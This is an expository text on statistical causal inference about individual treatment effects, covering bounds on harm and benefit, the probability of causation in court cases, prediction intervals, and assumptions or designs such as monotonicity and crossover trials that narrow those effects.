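Natural direct effects depend on the joint distribution of one person's values in two incompatible worlds. The individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), has the same problem in a simpler form. Even a perfect trial with infinitely many patients reveals only the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), not how often each pair of values occurs together.

### Four response types

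The four possible cases in the aspirin example correspond to four types of patient. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) takes this classification from a 1973 paper by Copas. In the last column, t is the unknown share of patients who always recover. The recovery rates are 60% with treatment and 40% without, as in the running example.

| Type | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Share of patients |
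|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 − t |
| Hurt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 − t |
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 | 0 | t |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 | t |

Treated patients recover if they are helped or always recover, so those two shares add up to 0.6. Untreated patients recover if they are hurt or always recover, so those shares add up to 0.4. All four shares add up to 1. That gives three equations for four unknowns, which leaves t free. (The last two shares are equal only because 60% and 40% happen to add up to 100%.)

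The Fréchet bounds limit t, the share of patients who would recover either way. If a share a of a population has one characteristic and a share b has another, the share with both lies between max{0, a + b − 1} and min{a, b}. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, and if a and b add up to more than 1, the groups must overlap by at least the excess. Here 60% would recover with treatment and 40% without, so t is between 0 and 0.4. The treatment helps between 20% and 60% of patients and hurts between 0% and 40%. The average effect is the share helped minus the share hurt, so t cancels out and the average effect is 0.2.

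The two extreme populations look like this for every 100 patients:

| | Least harm (t = 0.4) | Most harm (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 20 | 60 |
| Hurt | 0 | 40 |
| Always recover | 40 | 0 |
| Never recover | 40 | 0 |
| Would recover with treatment | 20 + 40 = 60 | 60 + 0 = 60 |
| Would recover without treatment | 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 + 0 = 40 |

These are the two completions of the ten-patient table that satisfied strong ignorability. A very large trial would show recovery rates of 60% and 40% under either one.

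The difference matters to patients. At most 60 of the 100 can recover in the least-harm population, whereas all 100 could recover in the most-harm population if a doctor could tell the types apart and treated only the 60 whom the treatment helps. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, imagine a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. They think it unclear whether a regulator should approve it, even though its average effect is positive.

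### What a trial identifies

A perfect trial identifies any quantity we can calculate from the separate distributions of Y(0) and Y(1), but generally not quantities that depend on how the two outcomes are paired.

| Quantity | Least harm | Most harm | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Risk ratio, P(Y(1) = 1) / P(Y(0) = 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Share harmed | 0 | 0.4 | No |
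| Variance of the individual effect | 0.16 | 0.96 | No |
| Median individual effect | 0 | 1 | No |
| Probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment | 1/3 | 1 | No |

The mean of the individual effects equals the difference between the mean outcomes with and without treatment, but the median individual effect need not equal the difference between the medians, and the same is true of other quantiles. Suppose a third of people sleep six hours without a drug, a third seven and a third eight, and the distribution is the same with the drug. The differences between the medians and between all other matching quantiles are then zero. The drug may affect nobody. It may also make people who would have slept six hours sleep seven, those who would have slept seven sleep eight, and those who would have slept eight sleep six. In that case, the drug changes everyone's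 sleep, and the median individual effect is a gain of one hour. As Wang and colleagues point out, a difference between quantiles describes a shift in the population's distribution and need not be the effect on any particular person.

They also separate interventional questions, about what would happen if everyone received a treatment, from counterfactual questions about a person whose outcome we already know. They borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing heads is no better than guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But we know from the rules of the game that guessing tails would have won you $10,000, since the coin landed tails. An experiment that assigned guesses at random and recorded only who won would find the same winning rate for both guesses, just as it would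 if the guess affected nobody's winnings.

### Averages within covariate groups

Ignorability identifies average effects within groups of similar patients, and people sometimes call these averages individualized effects. In the severity example, if ignorability holds given severity, the drug raises the recovery rate of severe cases from 20% to 40%, an average effect of 0.2. But each severe patient has an effect of −1, 0 or 1, so none has an effect of 0.2.

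The Fréchet bounds apply within each group too. The drug could help 20% to 40% of severe cases and hurt up to 20%. Among mild cases, whose recovery rate rises from 70% to 80%, it could help 10% to 30% and hurt up to 20%. The overall recovery rates of 60% and 45% alone would allow the drug to hurt up to 40% of all patients, so knowing severity narrows the possibilities. But some uncertainty remains as long as patients with the same covariates can differ in how they respond.

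A group's average effect equals each member's effect only if the effect is the same for everyone. For example, if everyone in a group would recover with treatment and nobody would without it, every member's effect is 1. Lei and Candès think it is unrealistic in everyday problems to expect both covariates that explain most of the variation in outcomes and a nearly perfect estimate of the average effect at every covariate value.

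A patient may still need only the group average to choose a treatment. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) imagine that Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large trial of people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without. If she wants the best chance of losing her headache, she should take the aspirin, and the joint distribution of the potential outcomes is irrelevant.

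### The probability of causation

Now suppose that Ann took the aspirin and her headache went away. Did the aspirin cause this? Dawid and colleagues say that her earlier question was about the effects of causes and that this one is about the causes of effects. To answer the second, we need to know whether she would have recovered without the aspirin, and we can't learn that from the trial.

The probability of causation is the probability that a treated person who had the outcome would not have had it without treatment:

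PC = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1).

In a randomized trial, this is the share of patients helped divided by the share who recover with treatment. (This step uses strong ignorability, but Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, show that the weak version gives the same bounds.) The share helped is P(Y(1) = 1) − t, and t can't exceed P(Y(0) = 1). So

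PC ≥ [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(Y(1) = 1) = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the risk ratio, also called the relative risk. In the running example RR is 1.5, so PC is at least one third. Of every 100 treated patients, 60 recover, and at most 40 of those would have recovered without treatment. At least 20 of the 60 therefore owe their recovery to it.

The upper bound is the smaller of 1 and P(Y(0) = 0) / P(Y(1) = 1), and in the running example it is 1. In Ann's case RR is 2.5, so the probability that the aspirin cured her headache is between 60% and 100%. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove a single formula for the sharp bounds with any number of treatment and outcome levels.

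Courts face this question when someone who fell ill after exposure to a product sues the manufacturer. In these civil cases, the plaintiff usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease. If RR is above 2, the lower bound is above one half. Schachtman Law, a legal blog, quotes the 1994 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, which set the threshold at "a relative risk greater than 2.0". Defense lawyers in toxic exposure cases quickly adopted this argument.

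Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists decisions that applied the relative risk threshold of two. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), the court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if the relative risk is above two. Another decision, on breast implants, dismissed a relative risk of 1.24 as too close to 1 to be worth serious consideration.

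Dawid and colleagues explain that a relative risk above 2 implies that PC is above one half if there is no confounding, but a relative risk below 2 does not imply that PC is below one half. With a relative risk of 1.24, PC is at least 19%, and for a rare disease it could be as high as 100%. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 would fall ill without an exposure and 124 would with it. If the exposure never prevents the disease, it causes 24 of the 124 cases, but if it also prevents some cases, it must cause more than 24 to produce the same total.

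For the exposure to cause more than half of the 124 cases, it would have to prevent more than 38 of the 100 that would have occurred without it. Prevention on that scale would be surprising in a substance suspected of causing the disease, so a court may have good reason to conclude that PC is below one half, but only if it draws on knowledge of how the substance works. A plaintiff who relies only on a relative risk of 1.24 has also failed to show that PC is above one half, which may be enough to lose the case. Tian and Pearl therefore describe the threshold as a conservative interpretation of "more probable than not".

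A court also has to decide whether the study's participants were like the plaintiff. Dawid and colleagues point out that an onlooker who sees Ann take aspirin might infer that her headache is unusually bad, in which case the trial's recovery rates may not apply to her. Sampling error adds uncertainty. *Causality and Association* (2007) considers a stricter test that uses the lower confidence limit of the relative risk instead of the estimate.

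Probabilities of causation can add up to more than 100%, so they aren't shares of responsibility. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. If removing either the smoking or the air pollution alone would have prevented his cancer, then each of them caused it.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible data on the effects of causes can only narrow the probability of causation (PC) to an interval. Dawid and colleagues end by sympathizing with a judge who has to decide on the balance of probabilities when PC is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.8.

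### Prediction intervals for a binary outcome

We can ask for a range that probably contains the effect on a patient instead of asking for the exact effect. A 95% prediction interval for the individual effect contains Y(1) − Y(0) for at least 95% of the population. Because a trial doesn't identify the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, an interval is valid only if it has this coverage under every joint distribution that fits the data.

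Zhang and Richardson prove that if recovery rates with and without treatment both lie between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% prediction interval for the individual effect on a binary outcome is [−1, 1], which anyone could have given before the trial. The proof considers the population with the most harm that these rates allow, where the share of people harmed by treatment equals the smaller of P(Y(0) = 1) and P(Y(1) = 0). Both probabilities are above 5%, so the interval must include −1. The same argument with the outcomes exchanged shows that it must also include 1.

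This holds even for very effective treatments. If 90% of patients recover with treatment and 10% without, the treatment helps at least 80% of them, but it could hurt 10%, so the interval is still [−1, 1]. Zhang and Richardson call such data entirely uninformative about the individual effect. That seems too strong, since it is valuable to know that a treatment helps at least 80% of patients. The interval is a coarse summary because it has to include any effect that more than 5% of patients might have.

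Shorter intervals are possible when recovery is very rare or nearly certain in at least one of the groups.

| Condition | Example: recovery with and without treatment | Valid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% recover without treatment, or at least 95% recover with it | 60%, 3% | [0, 1] |
| At most 5% recover with treatment, or at least 95% recover without it | 3%, 60% | [−1, 0] |
| The two recovery rates, or the two non-recovery rates, add up to at most 5% | 3%, 1% | 0 only |
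| Treatment raises the recovery rate by at least 95 points | 99%, 2% | 1 only |
| Treatment lowers the recovery rate by at least 95 points | 2%, 99% | −1 only |

In the first example, a treatment can't hurt more than 3% of patients, because only 3% would have recovered without it.

A confidence interval for the average effect, by contrast, expresses uncertainty about a single number and shrinks towards that number as the trial grows. With a million patients in the running example, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.002 on either side of 0.2, while the prediction interval would still be [−1, 1].

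The two intervals can even seem to conflict. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial of 50,000 people in which treatment helps 3%, hurts 1% and doesn't affect the other 96%. The confidence interval for the average effect, 0.017 to 0.022, excludes zero. But the prediction interval contains only zero, because the recovery rates of 3% and 1% add up to less than 5%.

They relate this to two null hypotheses: Neyman's, that the average effect is zero, and Fisher's, that the effect is zero for every individual. In their view, the simulated data are evidence against Neyman's hypothesis and, perhaps paradoxically, for Fisher's. But if the average effect is not zero, the treatment must affect somebody, so Fisher's hypothesis is also false. The data support only the weaker claim that treatment makes no difference to at least 95% of people.

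### Continuous outcomes

For a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, we can always construct a valid interval for individual effects from a range that contains 97.5% of the distribution of Y(1) and another that contains 97.5% of the distribution of Y(0). The interval runs from the bottom of the first range minus the top of the second to the top of the first minus the bottom of the second. At most 2.5% of people fall outside each range, so at most 5% fall outside either, and the interval covers at least 95% of individual effects no matter how the outcomes are paired.

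Suppose blood pressure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, and its mean is 140 with a drug and 150 without. The average effect is −10, and the 95% interval for an individual's effect runs from about −77 to 57. This is not much wider than necessary. Zhang and Richardson show that every valid 95% interval must include both the 95th percentile of Y(1) minus the 5th percentile of Y(0) and the 5th percentile of Y(1) minus the 95th percentile of Y(0), which are about 39 and −59 here. Yet the drug might lower everyone's blood pressure by exactly 10 points, since that would produce the same two distributions.

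A valid interval can exclude zero only if the two distributions hardly overlap. We can conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure in at least 95% of people only if, for some blood pressure level, the proportion of people at or below that level is at least 95 percentage points higher with the drug than without it. With these normal distributions, the drug would have to lower the mean by about 59 points.

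### What conformal intervals promise

The calculations so far assume that we know the distributions of Y(0) and Y(1) exactly. Lei and Candès use conformal inference to construct intervals from finite samples. To predict Y(1), an analyst divides the treated patients into two sets and uses the first to fit a model that gives a range of likely outcomes for each patient. The analyst then widens these ranges until they cover, say, 95% of the outcomes in the second set. Ranges from a bad model need more widening. If the probability of treatment depends on covariates, the analyst weights the patients in the second set based on that probability.

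In a randomized trial with full compliance, the resulting interval covers a new patient's Y(1) with at least 95% probability, whatever the sample size and however poor the model. For someone who was in the trial, the analyst knows one potential outcome and can turn an interval for the other into an interval for the effect. For a new patient, both outcomes are unknown, and the simplest method is to combine two 97.5% intervals, as in the blood pressure example.

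The guarantee is an average over patients and may not hold for patients with particular covariates. Zhang and Richardson give an example in which three quarters of a population belong to a group where everyone recovers with treatment and nobody does without it. In the remaining quarter, 80% recover with treatment and 20% without. Overall, 95% recover with treatment and 5% without, so the treatment helps at least 90% of people, and an interval containing only 1 is a valid 90% prediction interval. But for someone known to belong to the smaller group, the only valid 90% interval is [−1, 1], since the treatment could hurt as many as 20% of that group.

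Conformal inference doesn't identify the joint distribution either, so its intervals are often wide. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) notes that these intervals may be substantially wider than confidence intervals for the average effect among patients with the same covariates. Lei and Candès tried the method on data modeled on a trial of a program to change students' beliefs about learning. They found some evidence of positive individual effects only after lowering the coverage below about 75%.

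They also propose a method that usually gives shorter intervals for new patients, but it carries no guarantee. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, show how it can fail. Suppose Y(0) and Y(1) are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the covariates don't predict either. The uncertainty about the effect then has a standard deviation of 1 for a trial participant, who has one unknown outcome, and about 1.4 for a new patient, who has two. The method gives new patients intervals that are wide enough only for participants, so a nominal 90% interval covers about 75.5% of new patients' effects.

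In observational studies, investigators also don't know the probability of treatment at each covariate value. Lei and Candès prove that their intervals for each potential outcome have approximately the right coverage if investigators can accurately estimate either these probabilities or the quantiles of the potential outcomes. Tao and colleagues prove that strong ignorability and positivity alone are not enough, because any method that guarantees coverage for every distribution satisfying both must produce intervals of infinite average length.

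One of their proofs uses the fact that no two patients have exactly the same value of a continuous covariate, so no finite sample can reliably distinguish a population in which ignorability holds from one in which it fails. If it fails, the missing outcomes could be anything. The guarantee for trials still holds, because investigators chose the probability of treatment and therefore know it. In observational studies, a short interval always depends on some further assumption, for instance that the probability of treatment varies smoothly with age.

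### Neyman's variance problem

The pairing of Y(0) and Y(1) also affects how precisely a trial estimates the average effect on its own participants. Splawa-Neyman encountered this problem in his 1923 paper on crop trials.

Suppose a trial has N participants and randomly picks half of them, n = N/2, for treatment. The estimate is the mean outcome of the treated minus the mean outcome of the untreated. The sum of Y(0) over the untreated equals its sum over everyone minus its sum over the treated, so

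estimate = (1/n) × [sum of Y(0) + Y(1) over the treated − sum of Y(0) over everyone].

The last sum is the same for every allocation. Chance therefore affects the estimate only through the treated group's mean of Y(0) + Y(1), which depends on how each person's two outcomes are paired. The variance of that mean over all possible random halves is the variance of Y(0) + Y(1) among the participants, divided by N. The variance of a sum plus the variance of the corresponding difference equals twice the two separate variances added together, so

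variance of the estimate = S₁²/n + S₀²/n − S_τ²/N,

where S₁², S₀² and S_τ² are the variances among the participants of Y(1), Y(0) and the individual effect (with N − 1 in the denominator). A trial can estimate S₁² and S₀² but not S_τ².

The two extreme populations show how much the last term can matter. Suppose a trial has 100 participants, with exactly the numbers of each type in the earlier table.

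| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error without the last term | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |
| True standard error | 9.0 points | 0 |

In the most-harm population, everyone recovers under exactly one of the two treatments, so Y(0) + Y(1) = 1 for every participant. If a helped person in the untreated group trades places with a hurt person in the treated group, both groups' recovery counts rise by one. The estimate is therefore exactly 20 percentage points in every allocation, but investigators who see only one allocation cannot know this.

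Investigators usually leave out the last term. Since S_τ² can't be negative, the resulting standard error is never too small on average, and confidence intervals based on it tend to be too wide. Subtracting the smallest value of S_τ² that fits the two separate distributions would reduce the standard error slightly, from 9.8 to 9.0 points in this example.

The last term is zero if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. It also cancels if the participants are a random sample from a much larger population and the investigators want that population's average effect, because sampling then adds, on average, a variance of S_τ²/N, which offsets the term they can't estimate.

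## Further assumptions that narrow or identify individual effects

In the running example, the only number a perfect trial leaves unknown is t, the share of patients who would recover with or without treatment. This share can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the treatment hurts between 0% and 40% of patients. To narrow this range, investigators need an assumption about how individuals respond, or a different kind of data.

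### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that treatment hurts nobody. The share of patients it hurts, 0.4 − t, is then zero, so t = 0.4. Treatment helps 20% of patients, while 40% would recover with or without it and 40% would not recover either way. The probability of causation equals its lower bound of one third.

The assumption also determines the effect for some individual patients. A treated patient who did not recover would not have recovered without treatment either, and an untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered with treatment. The treatment has no effect on these patients, who make up 40% of the total. Every other patient has a one-in-three chance of being someone the treatment helps.

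A trial refutes monotonicity if treatment lowers the average recovery rate in any group defined by pre-treatment characteristics. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes another test, which uses the recovery rate when people choose their own treatment. Under monotonicity, people who would recover untreated will recover whatever they choose, and people who would not recover with treatment will not recover either way. The recovery rate under free choice must therefore lie between the rates in the two arms of the trial. Passing these tests is weak evidence for monotonicity, because a treatment that hurts 40% of patients can pass both. Investigators usually have to justify monotonicity from knowledge of how the treatment works, which is hard to do for any drug that can cause a fatal allergic reaction.

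### Rank preservation and constant effects

Rank preservation is a similar assumption for continuous outcomes. It requires each person to have the same rank in the population with treatment as without it. If F₀ and F₁ give the proportion of people at or below each value of Y(0) and Y(1), a person with untreated outcome y₀ would have the treated outcome

y₁ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(y₀)).

Suppose blood pressure is normally distributed, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15 without a drug, and a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 12 with it. A patient at 165 is one standard deviation above the untreated mean, so their blood pressure with the drug would be 152, a fall of 13 points. A patient at 135 would fall by 7 points, to 128.

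A randomized trial can refute rank preservation. Under this assumption, the tenth of people with the highest blood pressure would be the same people with or without the drug, so the top tenths of the two arms should have similar ages. If one is mostly over 70 and the other mostly under 50, the drug must have changed some people's ranks. Similar ages are weaker evidence for rank preservation, because people of the same age could have swapped ranks.

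*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) uses a more general condition, comonotonicity. If one person would have a higher outcome than another without treatment, the first must not have a lower outcome than the second with treatment. This allows ties, so it also applies to binary outcomes, where it means that treatment either hurts nobody or helps nobody. When the average effect is positive, that is the same as monotonicity. Comonotonicity always identifies the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, but when there are ties it may not identify each person's missing outcome.

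Kawakami and Tian consider comonotonicity plausible when two treatments differ only in dose or duration. They also study the opposite condition, countercomonotonicity, under which anyone who would do better than another person without treatment would do no better than that person with it. They suggest remedial education as an example, but a program would have to reverse the order of weak and strong pupils to qualify, not merely narrow the gap between them.

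Even if investigators accept neither condition, the variance of the individual effects must lie between the values that the two conditions imply. In the earlier blood pressure example, where the standard deviation was 15 points with and without the drug, the standard deviation of the individual effects is between 0 and 30 points.

Some analysts assume that the effect is the same for everyone. In the running example this is impossible, since the average effect is 0.2 and each patient's effect is −1, 0 or 1. For a continuous outcome, a constant effect shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so the standard deviations of 15 and 12 would refute it. Equal standard deviations do not establish it, because

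Var Y(1) = Var Y(0) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(Y(0), effect),

and the last two terms cancel if people with high values of Y(0) tend to have low effects.

The opposite error is to mistake varied outcomes for varied effects. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* simulates a trial of 30 patients in which outcomes vary in both the antidepressant and placebo groups. It notes that anyone who looks only at the antidepressant group may conclude that the drug works better for some patients than for others. Labelling patients as "responders" makes this error worse, as *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* explains for Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a trial counts anyone who improves by at least 10 points as a responder. A drug that adds one point to everyone's improvement will produce extra responders, all of whom would have improved by 9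 to 10 points without it.

### Known and assumed mechanisms

Sometimes we know the rule that produces the outcome. In the coin bet that Wang and colleagues describe, if you guessed heads and lost, we can infer from the rules that you would have won by guessing tails. This assumes that your guess didn't affect how the coin landed. If a cheat heard your guess before tossing, you might have lost either way.

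Structural equations could play the same role for patients, but models that agree on every average effect can disagree about individuals. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial that randomly assigns doses from 0 to 10. The average health score at dose t is m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), and U is an error term with a standard normal distribution. The following two models fit the trial equally well:

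Y(t) = m(t) + U at every dose,

Y(t) = m(t) + U below dose 5, and m(t) − U above it.

Because U and −U have the same distribution, the models imply the same distribution of scores at every dose. No trial that gives each person a single dose can distinguish the models, whatever its size.

They nevertheless give different predictions for Alice, who received dose 4 and scored 5. The average score at dose 4 is 7.8, so her U is −2.8. The average at dose 6 is 9.7, so she would have scored 6.9 at that dose under the first model and 12.6 under the second. De Lara also describes a third model, in which a person's scores at the two doses are only moderately correlated. Her score at dose 6 would then probably have been between 6.5 and 9.6.

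All three models have independent errors, so even that strong assumption does not identify individual effects. Rank preservation also holds in the first model, and in any model that adds the same error to the average at every dose. Analysts often choose this form for convenience and may not notice that they are making a claim about individuals. De Lara proposes that analysts specify the distribution of each potential outcome separately from how the outcomes are paired, so that they can change the untestable pairing without changing anything a trial could test.

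### Covariates and secondary variables

In the severity example, knowing how ill patients were reduced the largest possible share hurt. A covariate can also raise the smallest possible share, if treatment helps one group on average and hurts another. Suppose half the patients in the running example carry a certain gene:

| Group | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
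| Carriers | 90% | 30% | 60–70% | 0–10% |
| Non-carriers | 30% | 50% | 0–30% | 20–50% |
| Everyone, using the gene | 60% | 40% | 30–50% | 10–30% |
| Everyone, ignoring the gene | 60% | 40% | 20–60% | 0–40% |

The gene rules out monotonicity but leaves a wide range of possible values. Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the range shrinks to a single value only if, in every covariate group, the outcome of at least one treatment is certain.

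Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, identify the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1) using a covariate S that is associated with Y(0) but independent of Y(1) given Y(0). This independence means that once we know how a patient would fare without treatment, S gives no further information about how they would fare with it. Shahn and Madigan adapted the method from Wu and Mao, who used differences between several studies in place of S.

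Let θ₀ be the probability of recovering with treatment among patients who would not recover without it, and θ₁ the same probability among those who would. By the second condition, neither depends on S, so

P(Y(1) = 1 | S = s) = θ₀ P(Y(0) = 0 | S = s) + θ₁ P(Y(0) = 1 | S = s).

A trial identifies everything in this equation except θ₀ and θ₁, and a covariate with two levels gives two equations. Suppose the older half of the patients in the running example recover at rates of 50% with treatment and 20% without, and the younger half at rates of 70% and 60%. Then

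0.5 = 0.8θ₀ + 0.2θ₁ and 0.7 = 0.4θ₀ + 0.6θ₁,

which gives θ₀ = 0.4 and θ₁ = 0.9. The treatment helps 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of patients and hurts 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

The equations can also show that S was a bad choice. In the severity example, using severity as S gives θ₁ = 1.04. Since θ₁ is a probability and cannot be above 1, severity must violate the second condition.

Shahn and Madigan argue that the conditions hold exactly only in unusual circumstances. For example, if patients recover without treatment when they are young or have strong immune systems, older patients who would recover without treatment must have strong immune systems. If immunity also influences how well the treatment works, age and Y(1) are associated given Y(0). Here Y(0) is a collider, like the specialist visit in the earlier example. Shahn and Madigan expect most violations to be weak but consider sensitivity analysis essential.

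They applied the method to an experiment that mailed people appeals to vote, to find out whether the mailings deterred anyone from voting. They tried sex, age and past voting as S, and each gave an estimate of θ₁ above 1. After they adjusted for predicted turnout, the estimates were 1.00 for θ₁ and 0.054 for θ₀, which would mean that the mailings deterred nobody and persuaded about 5% of those who would not have voted. The usual confidence intervals are invalid when an estimate is at the edge of its possible range, so it is unclear how much deterrence the data rule out.

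### Treating the same person more than once

A crossover trial gives each patient both treatments in random order. Suppose someone with chronic pain has less pain in a week on the drug than in a week on placebo. Because the two results come from different weeks, they can be treated as the patient's Y(1) and Y(0), and their difference as the effect of the drug, only if the patient's condition is stable and the first treatment does not carry over into the second period. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* therefore recommends crossover trials only for stable conditions and for treatments that work quickly and wear off soon. Most crossover trials leave a washout period between treatments. The design does not work when the outcome is death or a permanent cure.

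Even when these conditions hold, a patient's results vary for reasons other than the treatment. Suppose every migraine patient has a 60% chance of recovering quickly from an attack with a drug and a 40% chance without it, with each attack independent of the others. In a trial that treats one attack per patient and leaves another untreated, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of patients will recover quickly only with the drug, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% only without it. The results would be the same if the drug always helped 36% of patients, always hurt 16% and made no difference to the rest.

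Senn has long argued that investigators have to repeat each treatment in the same patient to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose patients in the migraine trial take the drug for a third attack and leave a fourth untreated. Everyone who recovered quickly only with the drug the first time will do so again if response is a fixed trait, but only 36% of them will if all the patients are alike. *Submitted for Your Consideration* notes that repeated crossovers can also show how many patients do better on the treatment that is worse on average. This requires a further assumption, for example that the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments is the same in every period.

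*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* describes a trial of this kind, which gives each patient four blood pressure drugs and repeats two of them. Without the repetition, investigators could not tell whether a patient had responded better to one drug or had taken it in a better season. *Response heterogeneity* reports that repeated crossover trials are rare because they are often long and expensive, and sometimes unethical. For psychological therapies, it may also be unreasonable to assume that the effects of the first treatment wear off.

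A single-patient (n-of-1) trial repeatedly alternates treatments in one person to estimate that person's average effect over many occasions. The average is useful for choosing a long-term treatment, but it does not determine the effect on any particular occasion. If all the migraine patients are alike, each has an average effect of 0.2, but we still don't know whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered from that attack without the drug.

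These estimates are also imprecise. With ten treated and ten untreated attacks, the standard error of one patient's estimated effect is 22 percentage points, larger than the effect itself. Results from other patients can therefore be a better guide than the patient's own. Dawid and Senn cite a study by Shumaker and Metzler in which each subject took two formulations of a drug more than once. It found no evidence that the formulations' relative absorption differed between subjects, so the average over all subjects was a better estimate for each person than that person's own results. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* suggests that covariates might also help predict how strongly a patient responds.

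### Combining a trial with a survey

Mueller and Pearl propose to learn about individual effects by comparing a trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. In their simplest example, 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. If a survey finds that everyone survives when free to choose, the drug must affect some people, because otherwise choosing could not prevent deaths.

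Their main example concerns a drug for a deadly disease.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survived with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survived without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: chose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survived, among those who chose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survey: survived, among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

The trial alone implies that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of each sex and kills at most 21%. Adding the survey gives exact figures. Mueller and Pearl derive these figures from general bounds by Tian and Pearl, but the calculation is easier to follow if we divide people by the treatment they would choose, as Dawid and Senn do.

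In the survey, men who chose the drug and survived made up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. In the trial, 49% of all men given the drug survived. The men who would choose the drug account for all of these survivors, so every man who would avoid it must die if he takes it. Similarly, men who avoided the drug and survived made up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, which equals the whole survival rate without the drug. Every man who would choose the drug must therefore die without it. The same calculation for women completes the table:

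| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Saved | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Overall, the drug saves 27.9% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The men's data also fail the test for monotonicity, because 70% of men survived when free to choose, which is higher than either survival rate for men in the trial.

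The exact answers depend on unusual data. In each group, one treatment leads to certain death or certain survival. If the men's survival rate with the drug in the trial had been 48% instead of 49%, the implied survival rate among men who would avoid the drug would be negative. Dawid and Senn give a more typical example, with the same trial but a different survey, in which the drug helps between 28% and 40% of patients and hurts up to 12%. These ranges are still narrower than those from the trial alone.

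The method also requires people in the trial and the survey to have the same mix of preferences and potential outcomes, and to fare the same under a treatment whether or not they chose it. Dawid and Senn consider the first requirement very implausible. In the TARGET trial of arthritis drugs, two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols had patients who differed in important ways at the start, and the results for the same drug also differed between the sub-studies. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more. An impossible result, such as a negative survival rate, is evidence that one of the requirements has failed, but the requirements can also fail without producing an impossible result.

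With more than two treatments, the subtraction no longer works. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) describes an imaginary casino with three slot machines. Each day the casino predicts which machine a customer will choose and gives that machine a 40% chance of paying out. The remaining two have chances of 60% and 20%. Customers win 40% of the time on every machine, whether they choose it or an experimenter assigns it at random. These win rates would be the same if every machine always had a 40% chance of paying out, but only in the rigged casino could customers do better by switching to the right machine.

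### Do treatment decisions need individual effects?

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take the drug, while a man should be seriously concerned about a 21% chance that it will kill him. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a decision requires only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, given what is known about the patient. If nothing is known about a man's preference, he has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so he should take it.

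Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, benefit has probability 0.49 and harm 0.21, so the doctor withholds the drug and 21% survive. In every 100 men, 28 more die than if the doctor had treated them all.

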